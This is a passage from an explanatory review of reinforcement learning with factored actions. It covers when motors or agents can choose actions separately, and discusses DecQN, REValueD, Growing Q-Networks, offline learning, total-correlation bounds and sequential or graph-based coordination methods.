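However, Tallec and colleagues used the same expansion to prove that the Q-value of every action approaches V as the step shrinks, so a learner with imperfect estimates loses the ability to rank actions. In the table above, a network whose errors are about 0.05 can distinguish an own effect of 0.2 from noise, but not one of 0.02. In their experiments, standard deep Q-learning collapsed at small time steps. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Baird with demonstrating this sensitivity and with the usual remedy of learning the gap between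 Q and V and rescaling it. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) and *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) are still motivated by the same problem.

Separate choice therefore works best at intermediate step lengths, short enough that interactions are minor and long enough that each agent's own effect stands out from the errors. Nooranbakht and colleagues found that a motor's nine thrust levels scored similarly, which suggests that step lengths in robot benchmarks lie towards the short end of that range. Their method was meant to add thrust levels only next to ones scoring above 85 percent of the best, but every level did, so it added them all. However, the scores are averages over many states, and a thrust that is good in one state and bad in another gets a middling average,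 so the gaps within a single state are probably wider.

### Why full force is often enough

The expansion also explains why limiting each motor to three thrust levels does so little harm. To first order, an agent's contribution is its slope times its thrust. Thrust ranges from −1 to +1, so the best choice is +1 if the slope is positive and −1 if it is negative. At *d* = −1 and Δ*t* = 0.1, the x-agent gains 0.19 from full thrust and less than 0.10 from half thrust.

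Controllers that use only the extremes are called *bang-bang*, or bang-off-bang if they may also choose 0. Nooranbakht and colleagues attribute their appeal to Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control, which implies that controllers built to reach a goal in minimum time are bang-bang. Close to the goal, the straight line is no longer a good description. If *d* is −0.05 and Δ*t* is 0.1, the ideal correction is half a thrust by one agent, so full force overshoots.

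Bang-bang control requires a score that is linear in each thrust, but separate choice requires only a score that adds up across agents. A penalty on large thrusts shows the difference. *Growing Q-Networks*, by Seyde and colleagues, uses a penalty proportional to the average squared thrust. If a motor's score rises by 0.2 per unit of thrust and falls by 0.25 times the thrust squared, its best thrust is 0.4, so the extremes are no longer optimal. But the penalty is a sum over motors, so each motor can still find its own best thrust without knowing the others'.

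The type of command also matters. Seyde and colleagues note that acceleration control often filters coarse actions well enough, whereas velocity commands tend to need finer action levels. On simulated arm tasks with velocity commands, their agent performed poorly with two levels and well after moving to finer ones. An acceleration command changes velocity by an amount proportional to Δ*t*, but an ideal velocity command replaces the old velocity outright. The full size of the action then affects any part of V that depends on velocity, so a shorter time step no longer shrinks the interaction. Those tasks also penalised large commands, which by itself favours finer levels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the command type.

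### The argument in the paper's appendix

Seyde and colleagues offer an argument of their own for why a sum might suit robots. It assumes deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy, so that the Q-value is the reward plus the discounted value of one definite next state. If the reward is also a sum of one term per motor, then for *M* motors

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(r^j(s,a^j) + \frac{\gamma}{M}\,V(s')\right)$$

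They add that many robot rewards depend roughly linearly on the next state and that robot dynamics are control-affine. They call these "strong assumptions" and offer the argument as intuition.

Determinism is the mildest of the assumptions. The standard benchmarks have negligible built-in noise, and random disturbances that don't depend on the actions would only replace V with its average over the disturbances, which has the same kind of expansion if it is smooth.

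Control-affine dynamics describe a jointed body well between contacts. Motor torques enter the equations for the joints' accelerations linearly, with coefficients that depend on the current pose. Over a finite time step the pose changes, so the relation is only approximately linear.

The assumption that rewards are linear is harder to defend. When the dynamics are control-affine, a reward that is linear in the next state splits into one term per motor. But Seyde and colleagues describe Humanoid Walk as having an implicitly staged reward, under which the robot must first get up and then walk, and no linear function of the state can represent this. The point-mass reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere isn't linear either.

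The problem is the V(*s′*) term, which the formula splits equally among the motors. Because *s′* depends on what all the motors do, a motor's share isn't a function of its own action alone. Seyde and colleagues state the result for given transitions and fixed target values. For a single recorded transition, V(*s′*) is a number, which can always be split into *M* parts. But DecQN has to fit many transitions with one set of scores, including different joint actions taken in similar states. A sum can fit all of those only if V(*s′*) is additive in the actions.

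V(*s′*) is additive if V is linear, but linear rewards and control-affine dynamics don't guarantee a linear V. Suppose two agents push a mass, each adding its thrust to the velocity along its own axis, and a gauge shows the product of the two velocities from one step earlier. The reward is the gauge reading. The dynamics are control-affine because the thrusts only add to the velocities and the gauge depends on the old state. The reward is linear in the next state because it is one of the state's components. If the mass starts at rest and the episode lasts two steps, the first reward is 0 and the second is *aₓaᵧ*, the product of the two agents' first thrusts. With γ at 0.99, the Q-value of those thrusts is 0.99*aₓaᵧ*, which consists entirely of interaction. If each thrust is −1, 0 or 1, the Q-value is 0.99 when the agents push with the same sign, −0.99 when they push with opposite signs, and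 0 when either thrust is 0.

With time steps of Δ*t*, the thrusts in this example would change the velocities by *a*Δ*t*, and the interaction would shrink with Δ*t* squared. Starting from rest, however, the thrusts' own effects are also zero, as they were at *d* = 0. A sum is therefore adequate for many states of many robots because the time step is short and V is smooth, but the appendix's premises include neither condition. The argument also concerns one-step targets, which the matrix-game experiments used, whereas the robot runs used three-step returns.

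### Where the state-level account breaks

The expansion assumes smooth values, actions whose effects add up, short steps, and a reward with no interaction between simultaneous actions. When a problem violates any of these assumptions, coordination between actions can matter again.

Two robots are in contact with a crate that moves only if both push forward. The team receives a reward of 1 per second while the crate moves, and each robot loses 0.4 per second while it pushes in either direction. Pushing forward together therefore nets the team 0.2 per second, and idling nets 0. At the start of learning, each robot picks forward, back or nothing at random, so its partner pushes forward a third of the time. A forward push then changes the expected team reward by 1/3 − 0.4, or about −0.07 per second, and both robots learn to idle. Shortening the time step scales all the rewards and losses per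 step by the same factor, so the robots still learn to idle, because their pushes combine through a threshold rather than a sum.

Agents can choose their actions separately even when a robot makes and breaks contact with the ground. Every walking robot in the benchmarks does this, and DecQN controls them well. While a foot stays planted, the effects of small changes in torque roughly add up. Choosing separately becomes a problem when several agents must act together to cross a threshold.

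In one layout of CoopPush, Flavin and Sen's boulder-pushing test, particles can get in each other's way. If the particles on the left are already pushing a boulder to the right, those on the right should move aside, since pushing back produces a stalemate. In a second layout, no particle has time to reach another's boulder, so its best action never depends on the others. The state lists positions but not velocities, so a particle can't see directly who has been pushing. But it can see who is on which side of the boulder, so a convention such as "the left side pushes" could resolve the conflict in the first layout using only the shared state.

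At a low control frequency (Δ*t* = 1), the agents in the worked example overshoot. Following scores learned from random play, both push at full force, and *d* bounces between −1 and +1 indefinitely. If they keep learning while exploring around that policy with ε below 0.5, each learns that it is better to rest while the other pushes. If both start resting at once, *d* stays where it is. Flavin and Sen made the time step adjustable in CoopPush and note that precise thrusts gain an advantage as decisions become less frequent. A controller can imitate half thrust by alternating between full thrust and none only if it acts fast enough.

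Seyde and colleagues list an action repeat of 1 for their benchmarks, so the agent chooses a new action at every control step, and their results don't show what happens when it chooses less often. According to the expansion, DecQN should fall behind an ordinary DQN if the time step is lengthened and the discount is adjusted to match. This could be tested on a small body such as the walker, because a DQN can still estimate a value for each of its 729 joint actions. Those values would also show the interactions between motors directly, as the change in the effect of one motor's thrust when another motor reverses its thrust.

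When a task rewards simultaneous events, the reward depends on the combination of actions. It enters the Q-value as *r*(*s*, *a*)Δ*t*, which is the same order in Δ*t* as each agent's effect through the state, so faster control doesn't reduce its relative importance. The penalty game and the climbing game with reward on thrusts are both examples. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) constructs a one-step game of this kind, in which agents that each maximise their own score miss the best joint action even though the joint value is known exactly.

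Computer games and logistics provide more natural cases. *Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) considers problems in which one part of the action is a choice from a list and another is a number whose meaning depends on that choice. It argues that because the parts are so tightly coupled, optimising them independently often works poorly.

Flavin and Sen's Hybrid-Shoot isolates the difficulty. One agent selects a target, and two others choose the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a shot. In the dependent mode, a hit requires that the shot land on the selected target in the same step. With three targets left, three combinations score a hit, but if each agent picks a target at random, all three agree only one time in nine. A miss leaves the observation unchanged, so it doesn't show the agents what the others just tried, as velocity would. However, every agent can see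 the targets' positions, and "always shoot the first on the list" would be a perfect factored policy. As in the corridor, the agents have to settle on the same rule.

In the comparison of 220 configurations that included these tests, the best performers overall chose the parts of an action in sequence, basing each choice on the earlier ones. Additive methods remained competitive with less computation. Learners that scored every joint action trailed, although they can represent any interaction. Flavin and Sen suspect that the hundreds or thousands of outputs were too many for networks of that size. The reported averages combine tasks with strong and weak interactions, so they can't show how much additive methods lose when the reward depends on a simultaneous match.

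## How well do separate choices work in simulated robots?

Small games isolate one difficulty at a time. Robot benchmarks give some idea of how often those difficulties arise in a walking body, which small games can't. Seyde and colleagues ran DecQN on tasks from dm_control and on five tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, and other groups have since run modified versions of DecQN on many of the same tasks.

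### The 2022 comparison

Each motor had three thrust levels. Seyde and colleagues used the same hyperparameters (numbers set in advance, such as the learning rate and the exploration rate) for every task and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. Training lasted one million steps for a walking two-legged body, five million for the dog and 30 million for a running humanoid. A dm_control episode has 1,000 steps, each worth at most 1 point, so a perfect score is 1,000.

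The main baselines were D4PG and DMPO, two leading actor-critic methods of the time. These methods use one network (the critic) to estimate the value of actions and another (the actor) to output motor commands, which can be any number in a range. DecQN has no actor and chooses from only three commands per motor. It still performed about as well as both, including on the humanoid with 21 motors and the dog with 38, and sometimes better.

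SAC, another actor-critic method, beat DecQN on the humanoid but could not learn the dog tasks. QT-Opt, which samples joint actions and takes the one its critic rates highest, kept up with DecQN on small bodies but did worse on large ones. The ordinary DQN, which scores every joint action separately, ran out of memory on large bodies, so the humanoid and dog comparisons include no method of that kind.

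When camera images replaced the exact state, DecQN was competitive on several tasks with DrQ-v2 and Dreamer-v2, two methods for learning from images, but trailed them on Humanoid Walk. Its best runs on that task caught up, which suggests the problem was unreliable training more than a limit on what separately controlled motors can do. Noise in the rewards hurt DecQN more than D4PG, and a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns closed that gap.

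The last test used a simulated Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot, and was not scored. Each command was a target angle for a joint, chosen from 31 levels, and a low-level controller moved the joint towards it. The robot followed a circle five metres across at one metre per second about as well as one trained with PPO, the usual method for such tasks. The controller's torque is proportional to the gap between the target and actual angles, so the commands still act on the body through acceleration.

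### The strongest rivals also chose separately

In D4PG, DMPO and SAC, no motor's command depends on the command another motor has just drawn. DMPO and SAC use a *diagonal Gaussian* policy, which draws each command from its own bell curve:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal{N}\left(a_i;\,\mu_i(s),\,\sigma_i(s)^2\right)$$

The network takes the state as input and outputs a centre *μᵢ* and a width *σᵢ* for each motor. This is a factored policy with bell curves instead of lists of probabilities. "Diagonal" refers to the covariance matrix, which is zero off its diagonal. The dog's policy needs 76 numbers in each state, and letting the random parts of every pair of motor commands vary together would take another 703. The centres can move together as the state changes, because one network computes them all, but the random part of each command is independent of the others. D4PG outputs a single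 command per motor with no randomness, so its policy is factored too.

Diagonal Gaussian policies, which choose each motor's command separately, were already standard in continuous control before DecQN. The benchmark therefore compares ways of learning a factored policy and gives little evidence on how factored policies compare with joint ones. The methods differ more in their critics. The rival methods' critics take the whole vector of commands as input and can in principle represent any interaction between motors, while DecQN's can only add up a separate value for each motor. The similar scores suggest that this restriction does little harm on these tasks, although the methods also differ in their thrust levels and exploration. SAC did better on the humanoid, which could mean that interactions matter there or only that DecQN was learning inefficiently.

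### Noise in the learning target

Later work favours the second explanation. Ireland and Montana (2024), in *REValueD*, traced much of DecQN's trouble on large bodies to noise. Their analysis supposes that every estimate carries an independent error, spread evenly between −*b* and *b*. A learner that takes the maximum of *n* equally good options then overstates their value by an average of

$$b\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

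For the dog, a joint learner would take the maximum over 10¹⁸ options and overstate the value by almost exactly *b* every time. DecQN averages 38 maxima over three options each, so it overstates the value by only *b*/2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.063*b*. Because this error varies from state to state, it can change the ranking of actions, which a constant error would not.

The remedy is to train several critics and average their utilities. Ireland and Montana prove that using *K* critics divides the variance by *K*, and state that the average overstatement stays the same. The second claim doesn't fit the target they define, which averages the critics before taking the maximum. With ten critics and three options, averaging first cuts the overstatement from 0.5*b* to about 0.15*b*, so the method probably helps by reducing both the variance and the overstatement.

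Exploration adds another kind of noise, because on most steps some motor in the dog makes a non-greedy choice. If that choice turns out badly, DecQN's update lowers the utilities of all 38 chosen actions, including good ones. REValueD adds a penalty for moving a utility away from its recent value, with the weight

$$w_i = 1-e^{-|y-U_i|}$$

where *y* is the learning target and *Uᵢ* the motor's utility. If the utility is 90, a target of 90.1 gives a weight of about 0.1 and a target of 87 gives 0.95, so the penalty is strongest when another motor's mistake is the likely cause. This is a rough signal, because only the average of the utilities has to match the target.

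The mean scores over 10 seeds were:

| Task | DecQN | DecQN with several critics | REValueD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Stand | 605 | 833 | 916 |
| Humanoid Walk | 671 | 818 | 874 |
| Humanoid Run | 417 | 478 | 535 |
| Dog Walk | 641 | 820 | 862 |
| Dog Trot | 856 | 878 | 902 |
| Dog Run | 626 | 751 | 821 |

The average score over the six tasks rises from 636 to 818, and the extra critics account for about 70 percent of the gain. REValueD still chooses each motor's action separately and only adds the motors' utilities, so DecQN's lower scores on the largest bodies did not mark the limit of separate choice. That limit is harder to determine, since a score of 535 on Humanoid Run leaves plenty of room for improvement.

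### Starting with coarse actions

Three thrust levels give only crude control, and a real robot needs smoother commands to reduce energy use and wear. However, giving each motor more levels from the start makes learning harder. On Dog Walk, Ireland and Montana found that DecQN performed poorly with 30 levels and had barely begun to learn with 75. BDQ, which trains each motor separately against the target, did better there but learned nothing on the humanoid.

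In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde and colleagues start with two levels per motor and move to three, five and nine during training. The network has outputs for all nine from the start, and a mask hides those not yet in use. A motor that picks at random between two levels always pushes at full force, while one that picks among nine averages 56 percent of full force, so coarse actions move the body further early in training. With a penalty on large thrusts, the growing agent finished with higher scores than DecQN with two levels and explored better than DecQN with nine. D4PG scored close to zero on the humanoid under the heavier penalty. These runs used four seeds, fewer than the 2022 study.

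The method struggled at first with models of human muscle that have 39 action dimensions, again because its value estimates were inaccurate. The network overestimated values until Seyde and colleagues widened its layers from 512 units to 2,048 and lowered the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95. The lower γ cuts the weight of a reward 100 steps ahead from 37 percent to under 1 percent. With these changes, the method compared well with D4PG.

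Nooranbakht and colleagues tested SGQN, the successor that adds and removes levels according to their scores, on eight dm_control tasks with 2 to 12 motors for one million steps, mostly with seven seeds. SGQN had the highest mean on four tasks, came within 1.1 percent of the best on three more and trailed by 3.4 percent on Walker Run. The selective grid made no measurable difference. Adding levels everywhere gave the same rounded score in 19 of 20 runs, and the mean changed by at most 1.1 percent when levels were never removed.

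Starting with only three levels helped mainly by preventing failures. With all nine levels available from the start, the mean on Quadruped Walk fell from 927 to 818 because two of the five seeds did badly, while the others stayed close to the full method. Starting with five or seven levels instead of three raised the score slightly on Walker Run but lowered it on Hopper Hop, so no single starting point was best. Nooranbakht and colleagues never tested SGQN with the number of levels fixed at three, so it is unclear whether increasing the number during training helps. Epsilon-greedy choice also mattered, and did far better than the untuned softmax.

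The low DecQN scores that Nooranbakht and colleagues report seem more likely to come from a fault or a poor setting in their runs than from a weakness of the method. Their DecQN scored 182 on Reacher Easy, compared with 962 for SGQN, and 9 on Reacher Hard, where the 2022 study found DecQN competitive. SGQN updates its network eight times as often, but their version of Growing Q-Networks updated as rarely as their DecQN and still reached 966 on Reacher Easy. They did not investigate the gap.

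### The same tasks in 2026

The 2022 scores are no longer state of the art. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 40 control tasks after 100,000 to one million steps, whereas DecQN trained for 30 million steps on Humanoid Run. The WIMLE agent learns several models of the environment and trains on steps they generate, giving less weight to steps on which their predictions disagree. On Humanoid Run, it improved sample efficiency by more than 50 percent over the strongest competitor. On HumanoidBench, a separate suite of humanoid tasks, it solved 8 of 14 tasks, while SimbaV2 solved 5 and BRO solved 4.

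SimbaV2 and BRO both build on SAC, so they also draw each motor's command separately. Much of the progress since 2022 has come from better value estimates and learned models, and these methods still choose each motor's command without access to the commands chosen for the others. Methods that plan by simulating candidate trajectories are an exception, because they compare complete sets of motor commands before acting.

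### Learning from recorded data

All these agents collect their own experience, which suits an additive critic because the critic's estimates then only need to be accurate near the current policy. An *offline* learner has only a fixed set of recordings, so if it overrates an action missing from them, no later experience corrects the mistake.

Beeson, Ireland and Montana (2024) argue in *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* that separate scores help here. Suppose three actuators can each push up or down, and the recordings for some state contain only (up, up, up) and (down, down, down). A learner that scores joint actions has data on two of the eight, while a learner with separate scores has data on all six individual actions. The second learner can therefore estimate the value of (up, up, down), but the estimate is reliable only to the extent that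 the actuators' effects add.

Beeson and colleagues combined DecQN with four standard safeguards against overestimating the value of actions missing from the recorded data. In a maze, DecQN without a safeguard did no better than random movement. With a safeguard, it generally beat simple imitation of the recordings, though one of the four methods did poorly on data with many random steps. They also gave the same safeguard to a joint learner, which values each combination of actions separately. On Cheetah Run, going from three thrust levels to six raises the number of joint actions from 729 to 46,656. The joint learner got notably worse with that increase, and DecQN only slightly worse. In a maze with 15 on-off actuators, DecQN trained in 4 minutes, compared with 34 for the joint learner, and held up better with 250 recorded steps or fewer.

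Beeson and colleagues made their recordings with trained DecQN and REValueD agents, so the expert behaviour came from factored policies, which favours separate choice. They expect that an additive learner would probably fail at treatment with several interacting drugs. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses methods for estimating causal effects to study when decomposed estimates are unbiased, and reports gains in sample efficiency on control tasks and recorded sepsis treatment. Recorded data from teams gave a different result in *B3C* (2025), where a mixture free to break the monotonic rule consistently outperformed monotonic mixing and, except on some easy datasets, plain sums. The paper's explanation is that restricted mixtures misjudge joint actions that the recordings don't contain.

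### What the robot tasks leave out

The benchmark scores are good evidence that separate choices work on these tasks. An additive critic with three commands per motor can earn more than 800 of 1,000 points on five of the six humanoid and dog tasks in Ireland and Montana's table. But success is likely on these tasks because each motor's command is normally chosen using the full state, time steps are short, and the reward depends mostly on how the body moves. Success under these conditions is therefore weak evidence about teams that must act at the same instant, though a failure would be informative. All the bodies are also simulated, and Seyde and colleagues left physical robots to future work.

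Other benchmarks deliberately remove some of these advantages. *SAINT* (2025) uses a navigation test called CoNE, in which an agent switches on several movements at once. Some combinations move it forward efficiently, others cancel out, and some end in catastrophic failure. Adding pits makes more combinations dangerous, so a designer can increase the need for coordination without changing the rest of the task. The dm_control scores include no comparable variation, so a method's average over the suite can't predict how quickly its performance would fall as pits are added.

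## When must agents know each other's actions as well as the state?

Two robots, A and B, have to lift a table. The team earns 1 if they go to opposite ends and 0 if they go to the same end, so (left, right) and (right, left) are equally good. Both robots see the whole room. They can solve the task with fixed roles, where A always goes left and B always goes right, and neither needs to know what the other is doing. Like the corridor robots, they use a convention to break a tie.

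Suppose the team instead has to use both joint actions, each half the time. The robots can't use the state to decide between them, because it is the same in both cases. If each robot tosses its own coin, the four combinations are equally likely, and half the time both robots go to the same end. To avoid this, B has to learn something about A's choice, or both have to see the same coin toss.

### How far independent draws fall short

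*Relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the team's actual distribution over joint actions, *Q*, lies from the intended one, *P*:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log_2\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The intended distribution gives each good pair probability 1/2, and independent fair coins give it 1/4. Each pair contributes 1/2 × log₂ 2, so the loss is one bit. Biased coins make the loss larger. If A goes left 80 percent of the time and B goes right 80 percent of the time, they take opposite ends 68 percent of the time instead of 50, but the loss rises to 1.64 bits because (right, left) is rare.

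*Decentralized Master-Mind* gives the general formula. Let *X* be everything the agents know between them when they commit to their actions, *Xᵢ* the part that agent *i* knows, and *X₋ᵢ* the rest. The smallest average loss that separate policies *qᵢ* can reach is

$$\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_X\, D\Big(P(A\mid X)\,\Big\|\,\prod_i q_i(A_i\mid X_i)\Big)=TC(A\mid X)+\sum_i I(A_i;X_{-i}\mid X_i)$$

The term *TC* is the conditional *total correlation*, which extends mutual information to more than two variables:

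$$TC(A\mid X)=\sum_i H(A_i\mid X)-H(A\mid X)$$

Here *H* is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a choice. In the table task, recording each robot's choice takes one bit, and recording both together also takes one bit, because B's choice follows from A's. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The remaining sum is the loss from information that an agent lacks and others have, and it is zero when all agents share one observation.

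The proof splits the loss of any set of separate policies into total correlation, missing information and learning error, none of which can be negative. More data and bigger networks reduce only the learning error.

The loss can be very large for a big team. If 38 agents must all choose the same one of two options, with each option used half the time, the total correlation is 38 − 1 = 37 bits. In these symmetric examples, a loss of *g* bits means that independent draws succeed with probability 2 to the power −*g*, so 38 agents tossing fair coins have about one chance in 137 billion of all agreeing.

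The formula measures distance from a distribution but doesn't directly measure reward, so the loss matters only when a team needs the mixture. In the table task, fixed roles never produce (right, left), which makes their relative entropy infinite, yet they earn the full reward.

### Where a team needs the mixture

Agents that learn by imitation can fail to coordinate even when fixed roles would be enough. Standard imitation training looks for the separate policies that minimise the loss, and those policies copy how often each agent took each action. If the recorded experts used two arrangements equally often, each robot learns to choose its role at random, independently of the other. This team fails half the time, yet its loss is lower than that of a team with fixed roles that never fails.

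*Decentralized Master-Mind* tested this with two agents that had to swap places through a narrow passage with one side cell. Two expert demonstrations solved the task, with a different agent giving way in each. When either agent could yield, three existing path-finding methods chose a compatible pair of moves 49.5 to 50.3 percent of the time. One of them, LC-MAPF, let the agents exchange four rounds of messages beforehand. The messages didn't help because they described the ambiguous situation both agents already faced.

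Pooling recordings from different crews causes the same problem. Suppose one crew always plays (left, right) and another always plays (right, left). Each crew follows a factored policy, but the pooled data contain one bit of dependence between the actions. If each example is labeled with its crew, the learner can remove this dependence by treating the label as part of the shared observation. After training, the team can fix the label to one value.

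Exploration is a milder case. Suppose the robots currently play (left, right) and explore separately with ε = 0.1. Each deviates on one step in 20, so they try (right, left) on only one step in 400 but clash on nearly one in 10. If one shared random draw decided whether the team explores and which of the four joint actions it tries, the robots would try (right, left) on one step in 40 and clash on one in 20.

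Against an opponent who adapts, agents may need to randomize together to earn the most reward. Suppose two attackers must split up, and the one with the ball scores only if a defender guards the other side. If their roles are fixed, a defender who knows them always stops the attack. If each attacker flips a separate coin, they split up half the time and the defender guesses wrong in half of those cases, so they score one time in four, which is the best that separate choices can guarantee. If they share a coin, they always split up and score half the time. The theorem about optimal factored policies assumes a fixed environment, so it doesn't cover a game with a defender who adapts.

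### Choosing in sequence

The most direct remedy lets B see A's choice before committing. A tosses a coin and B takes the other end. By the chain rule of probability, the same scheme can reproduce any joint distribution over any number of agents:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid s,\,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Policies of this form are called *autoregressive*, and they are slower to run because each action depends on the earlier ones. The dog's 38 motors would need 38 network evaluations in sequence, whereas 38 separate networks could run in parallel. In a team of robots, each choice also has to reach the later agents within the same time step, and an agent that misses a message has to guess what the earlier agent chose.

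The messages become unnecessary if the policies are deterministic and every agent sees the full state and has a copy of all the policies. Each agent can then work out the earlier choices for itself. But such a team doesn't randomise, so it can't produce the mixture.

Sequential choice also helps learners whose only goal is the best joint action. Separate learners can get stuck at a joint action that none of them can improve by changing its own action alone. When agents choose in sequence, later agents can respond to an earlier agent's change, so they can move together to a better joint action.

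*Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) illustrates this with three agents in a line, where payoffs depend on neighbouring pairs. The team earns 2 if all play 0 and 1.2 if all play 1, and in either case no agent can raise the payoff by switching alone. Suppose instead that the middle agent copies the left one and the right agent copies the middle one. If the left agent then switches from 1 to 0, the others follow, and the team's payoff rises from 1.2 to 2.

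### Seeing only some of the earlier actions

In that example, the right agent never needs to see the left agent's action. Ding and colleagues ask how many such observations a team can drop. Their *coordination graph* joins two agents if the joint Q-value contains a term that depends on both their actions, and their *action dependency graph* shows which agents' actions each agent sees before choosing. They prove that a policy is globally optimal if no agent can improve it alone, for any combination of earlier actions it might see, and if each agent sees the action of every earlier agent that shares a coordination link with it or with any agent that chooses after it.

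Suppose the left and right agents choose first, without seeing each other, and the middle agent then sees both. The middle agent might play 1 only if both neighbours do. If the left agent switches to 0, the middle one follows but the right one stays at 1, and the team earns no more than before. The clause about later agents rules this out by requiring the right agent to see the left agent's action, because the middle agent interacts with both.

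The number of links a team needs therefore depends on the order in which its agents choose. If 38 agents form a star, with one hub that interacts with all the others, letting the hub choose first takes 37 links, and the other agents can then choose simultaneously. If the hub chooses last, every agent must see all the earlier ones, which takes 703 links. A line of 38 agents choosing in order also needs only 37 links, but the last agent must wait for the other 37. Finding the best order is a hard combinatorial problem, so Ding and colleagues use a greedy heuristic.

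The theorem assumes that every agent sees the full state, that states and actions are finite, and that the coordination graph is known. The proof that the learning procedure converges also assumes that each agent always has a single best action, or else never switches between tied actions. The graph is the most demanding assumption because it has to describe the long-run Q-value as well as the immediate reward. Cars released by one traffic signal reach signals several blocks away, so a graph that joins only neighbouring junctions is at best an approximation. As with the motors of one body, such indirect interactions may be small when time steps are short.

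In one-step games on star, ring, tree and mesh graphs, agents with either sparse or full dependency graphs reached the optimum, while agents that saw no actions often did not. With nine traffic signals, seeing actions gave only a marginal advantage. On a difficult StarCraft II map, for which Ding and colleagues drew the coordination graph by hand, the sparse graph did better than ordinary QMIX and the full graph did worse. Each extra input gives the network more to learn from the same experience, so it is worth adding only if its benefit outweighs that burden.

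### Several rounds of choosing

The multi-round method of Tao and colleagues makes the agents choose several times before acting. After each round, it subtracts the payoff already secured. Each agent's network takes as input the whole team's choice from the previous round. Once the team has found the best joint action, every payoff for the next round is zero, so the agents could choose any joint action in that round. A separate network that estimates joint values therefore compares successive choices and stops the process when they no longer improve.

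So to act, the team needs every agent's provisional choice and a joint value network. The proof that each round improves on the last assumes finite action sets and an idealised QMIX that always finds the best-fitting monotonic function. It also requires the whole team to explore using a single shared random draw, at a rate below some unspecified threshold. The stopping rule depends on accurate joint values, which are hardest to learn for action combinations the team has rarely tried.

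Tao and colleagues tested the method on random games in which the agents got a positive reward only if they reached consensus. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions gave a positive reward, and the method always found the best one. With five agents and eight actions each, 8 of 32,768 did, and the method often missed the best one but still outperformed the competing methods.

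The greedy version doesn't randomise, so it can't give the robots at the table an even mixture. Like sequential choice without randomness, it is a way to find a good joint action.

### Sharing the coin

A shared random number, like the lamp in the corridor, is the easiest way to produce a mixture. One shared bit is enough for the two robots and for the 38 agents, even though the 38 agents' loss was 37 bits. The loss is larger because total correlation counts the same dependence once for every agent after the first.

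Agents training in a simulator can easily share a random draw, but a deployed team has to keep its random numbers aligned. If B falls one draw behind A, their bits are independent and they clash half the time, as they did without a common coin. An opponent who learns the sequence can also predict the whole team's actions.

Agents that can communicate can turn private randomness into shared randomness. *Decentralized Master-Mind* proposes a method in which each agent starts with random preferences and sends them to its neighbours. It then draws a tentative action based on their messages and shifts its preferences towards that action. After several rounds, it commits to the action it now prefers. The messages carry random tentative choices as well as descriptions of the situation, so agents can respond to each other's random choices before committing.

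In the narrow passage, this method chose compatible moves 94.8 percent of the time with four rounds, 99.6 percent with eight and 99.9 percent with twelve. It worked only because training kept replacing many of the tentative actions with the expert's. When the researchers phased out these replacements, the rate fell to about 50 percent. The method also solved 1,598 of 1,600 larger path-finding tasks in a benchmark, but it relied on a collision filter that uses every agent's position, and the agents themselves had no guarantee of choosing compatible moves.

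### What the impossibility proofs establish

*Action-Graph Policies* argues more strongly against having agents choose separately, proving that factored policies can't match coordinated ones. Its network takes all agents' observations and available actions and gives each agent a summary of how its options fit with the others'. Each agent then chooses its action separately.

One theorem concerns joint values that are known exactly. Two agents earn 3 for (0, 0), 2 for (1, 1) and −1 for a mismatch. The proof gives each agent a utility of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, and puts the rest of the value into a term that depends on both actions. Agents that follow their own utilities choose (1, 1) and miss the best pair. But a different split gives the same joint values:

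| Joint action | Joint value | Utilities in the proof, summed | Pair term in the proof | Alternative utilities, summed | Alternative pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The alternative gives each agent a utility of 1 for action 0, so both choose 0 and earn 3. A plain sum fitted to random play would also favour action 0, which averages 1 against 0.5 for action 1. The proof shows that individual utilities can lead agents to choose the wrong actions when a pair term holds part of the value, so a controller that learns pair terms has to use them when it acts. It doesn't rule out separate agents playing the best joint action, which they can do here by always choosing 0.

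Another proof adds a hidden bit that both agents must match. Separate policies then earn at most half the reward, but so does any joint controller that can't see the bit, which means the loss comes from missing information about the state.

A third proof concerns a real mixture, in which exactly one of *N* agents must act and each should be the one equally often. For two agents, this is the table task in another form. According to the proof, the network can produce a random variable shared by all agents. But the agents observe nothing in this game, and a deterministic network with a constant input has a constant output, so the random variable has to come from outside the network. Separate policies would do just as well if they could read it. The theorem also gives log *N* as a lower bound on the loss, but the calculation in the proof gives 1.17 bits for three agents, which is below log₂ 3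 = 1.58, and at most 1.45 bits for a team of any size.

In the main experiment of *Action-Graph Policies*, six agents must each act if and only if their private score is among the two highest. The new policies succeeded 95.7 percent of the time and the rival methods 23 to 45 percent. The paper compares the rivals with a limit of 32.9 percent, the chance that exactly two agents act if each does so independently with probability 1/3. That limit assumes all agents use the same probability. If the task were only to have exactly two agents act, designating two agents in advance would succeed every time.

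The scores make designated agents useless, but they also change what the test measures, because the network passes information about the scores between agents. If all six agents could see all the scores, each could check whether its own was in the top two, and they could choose separately and succeed every time. So the gain is probably better evidence for sharing observations than for sharing actions.

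### Comparing the ways of choosing

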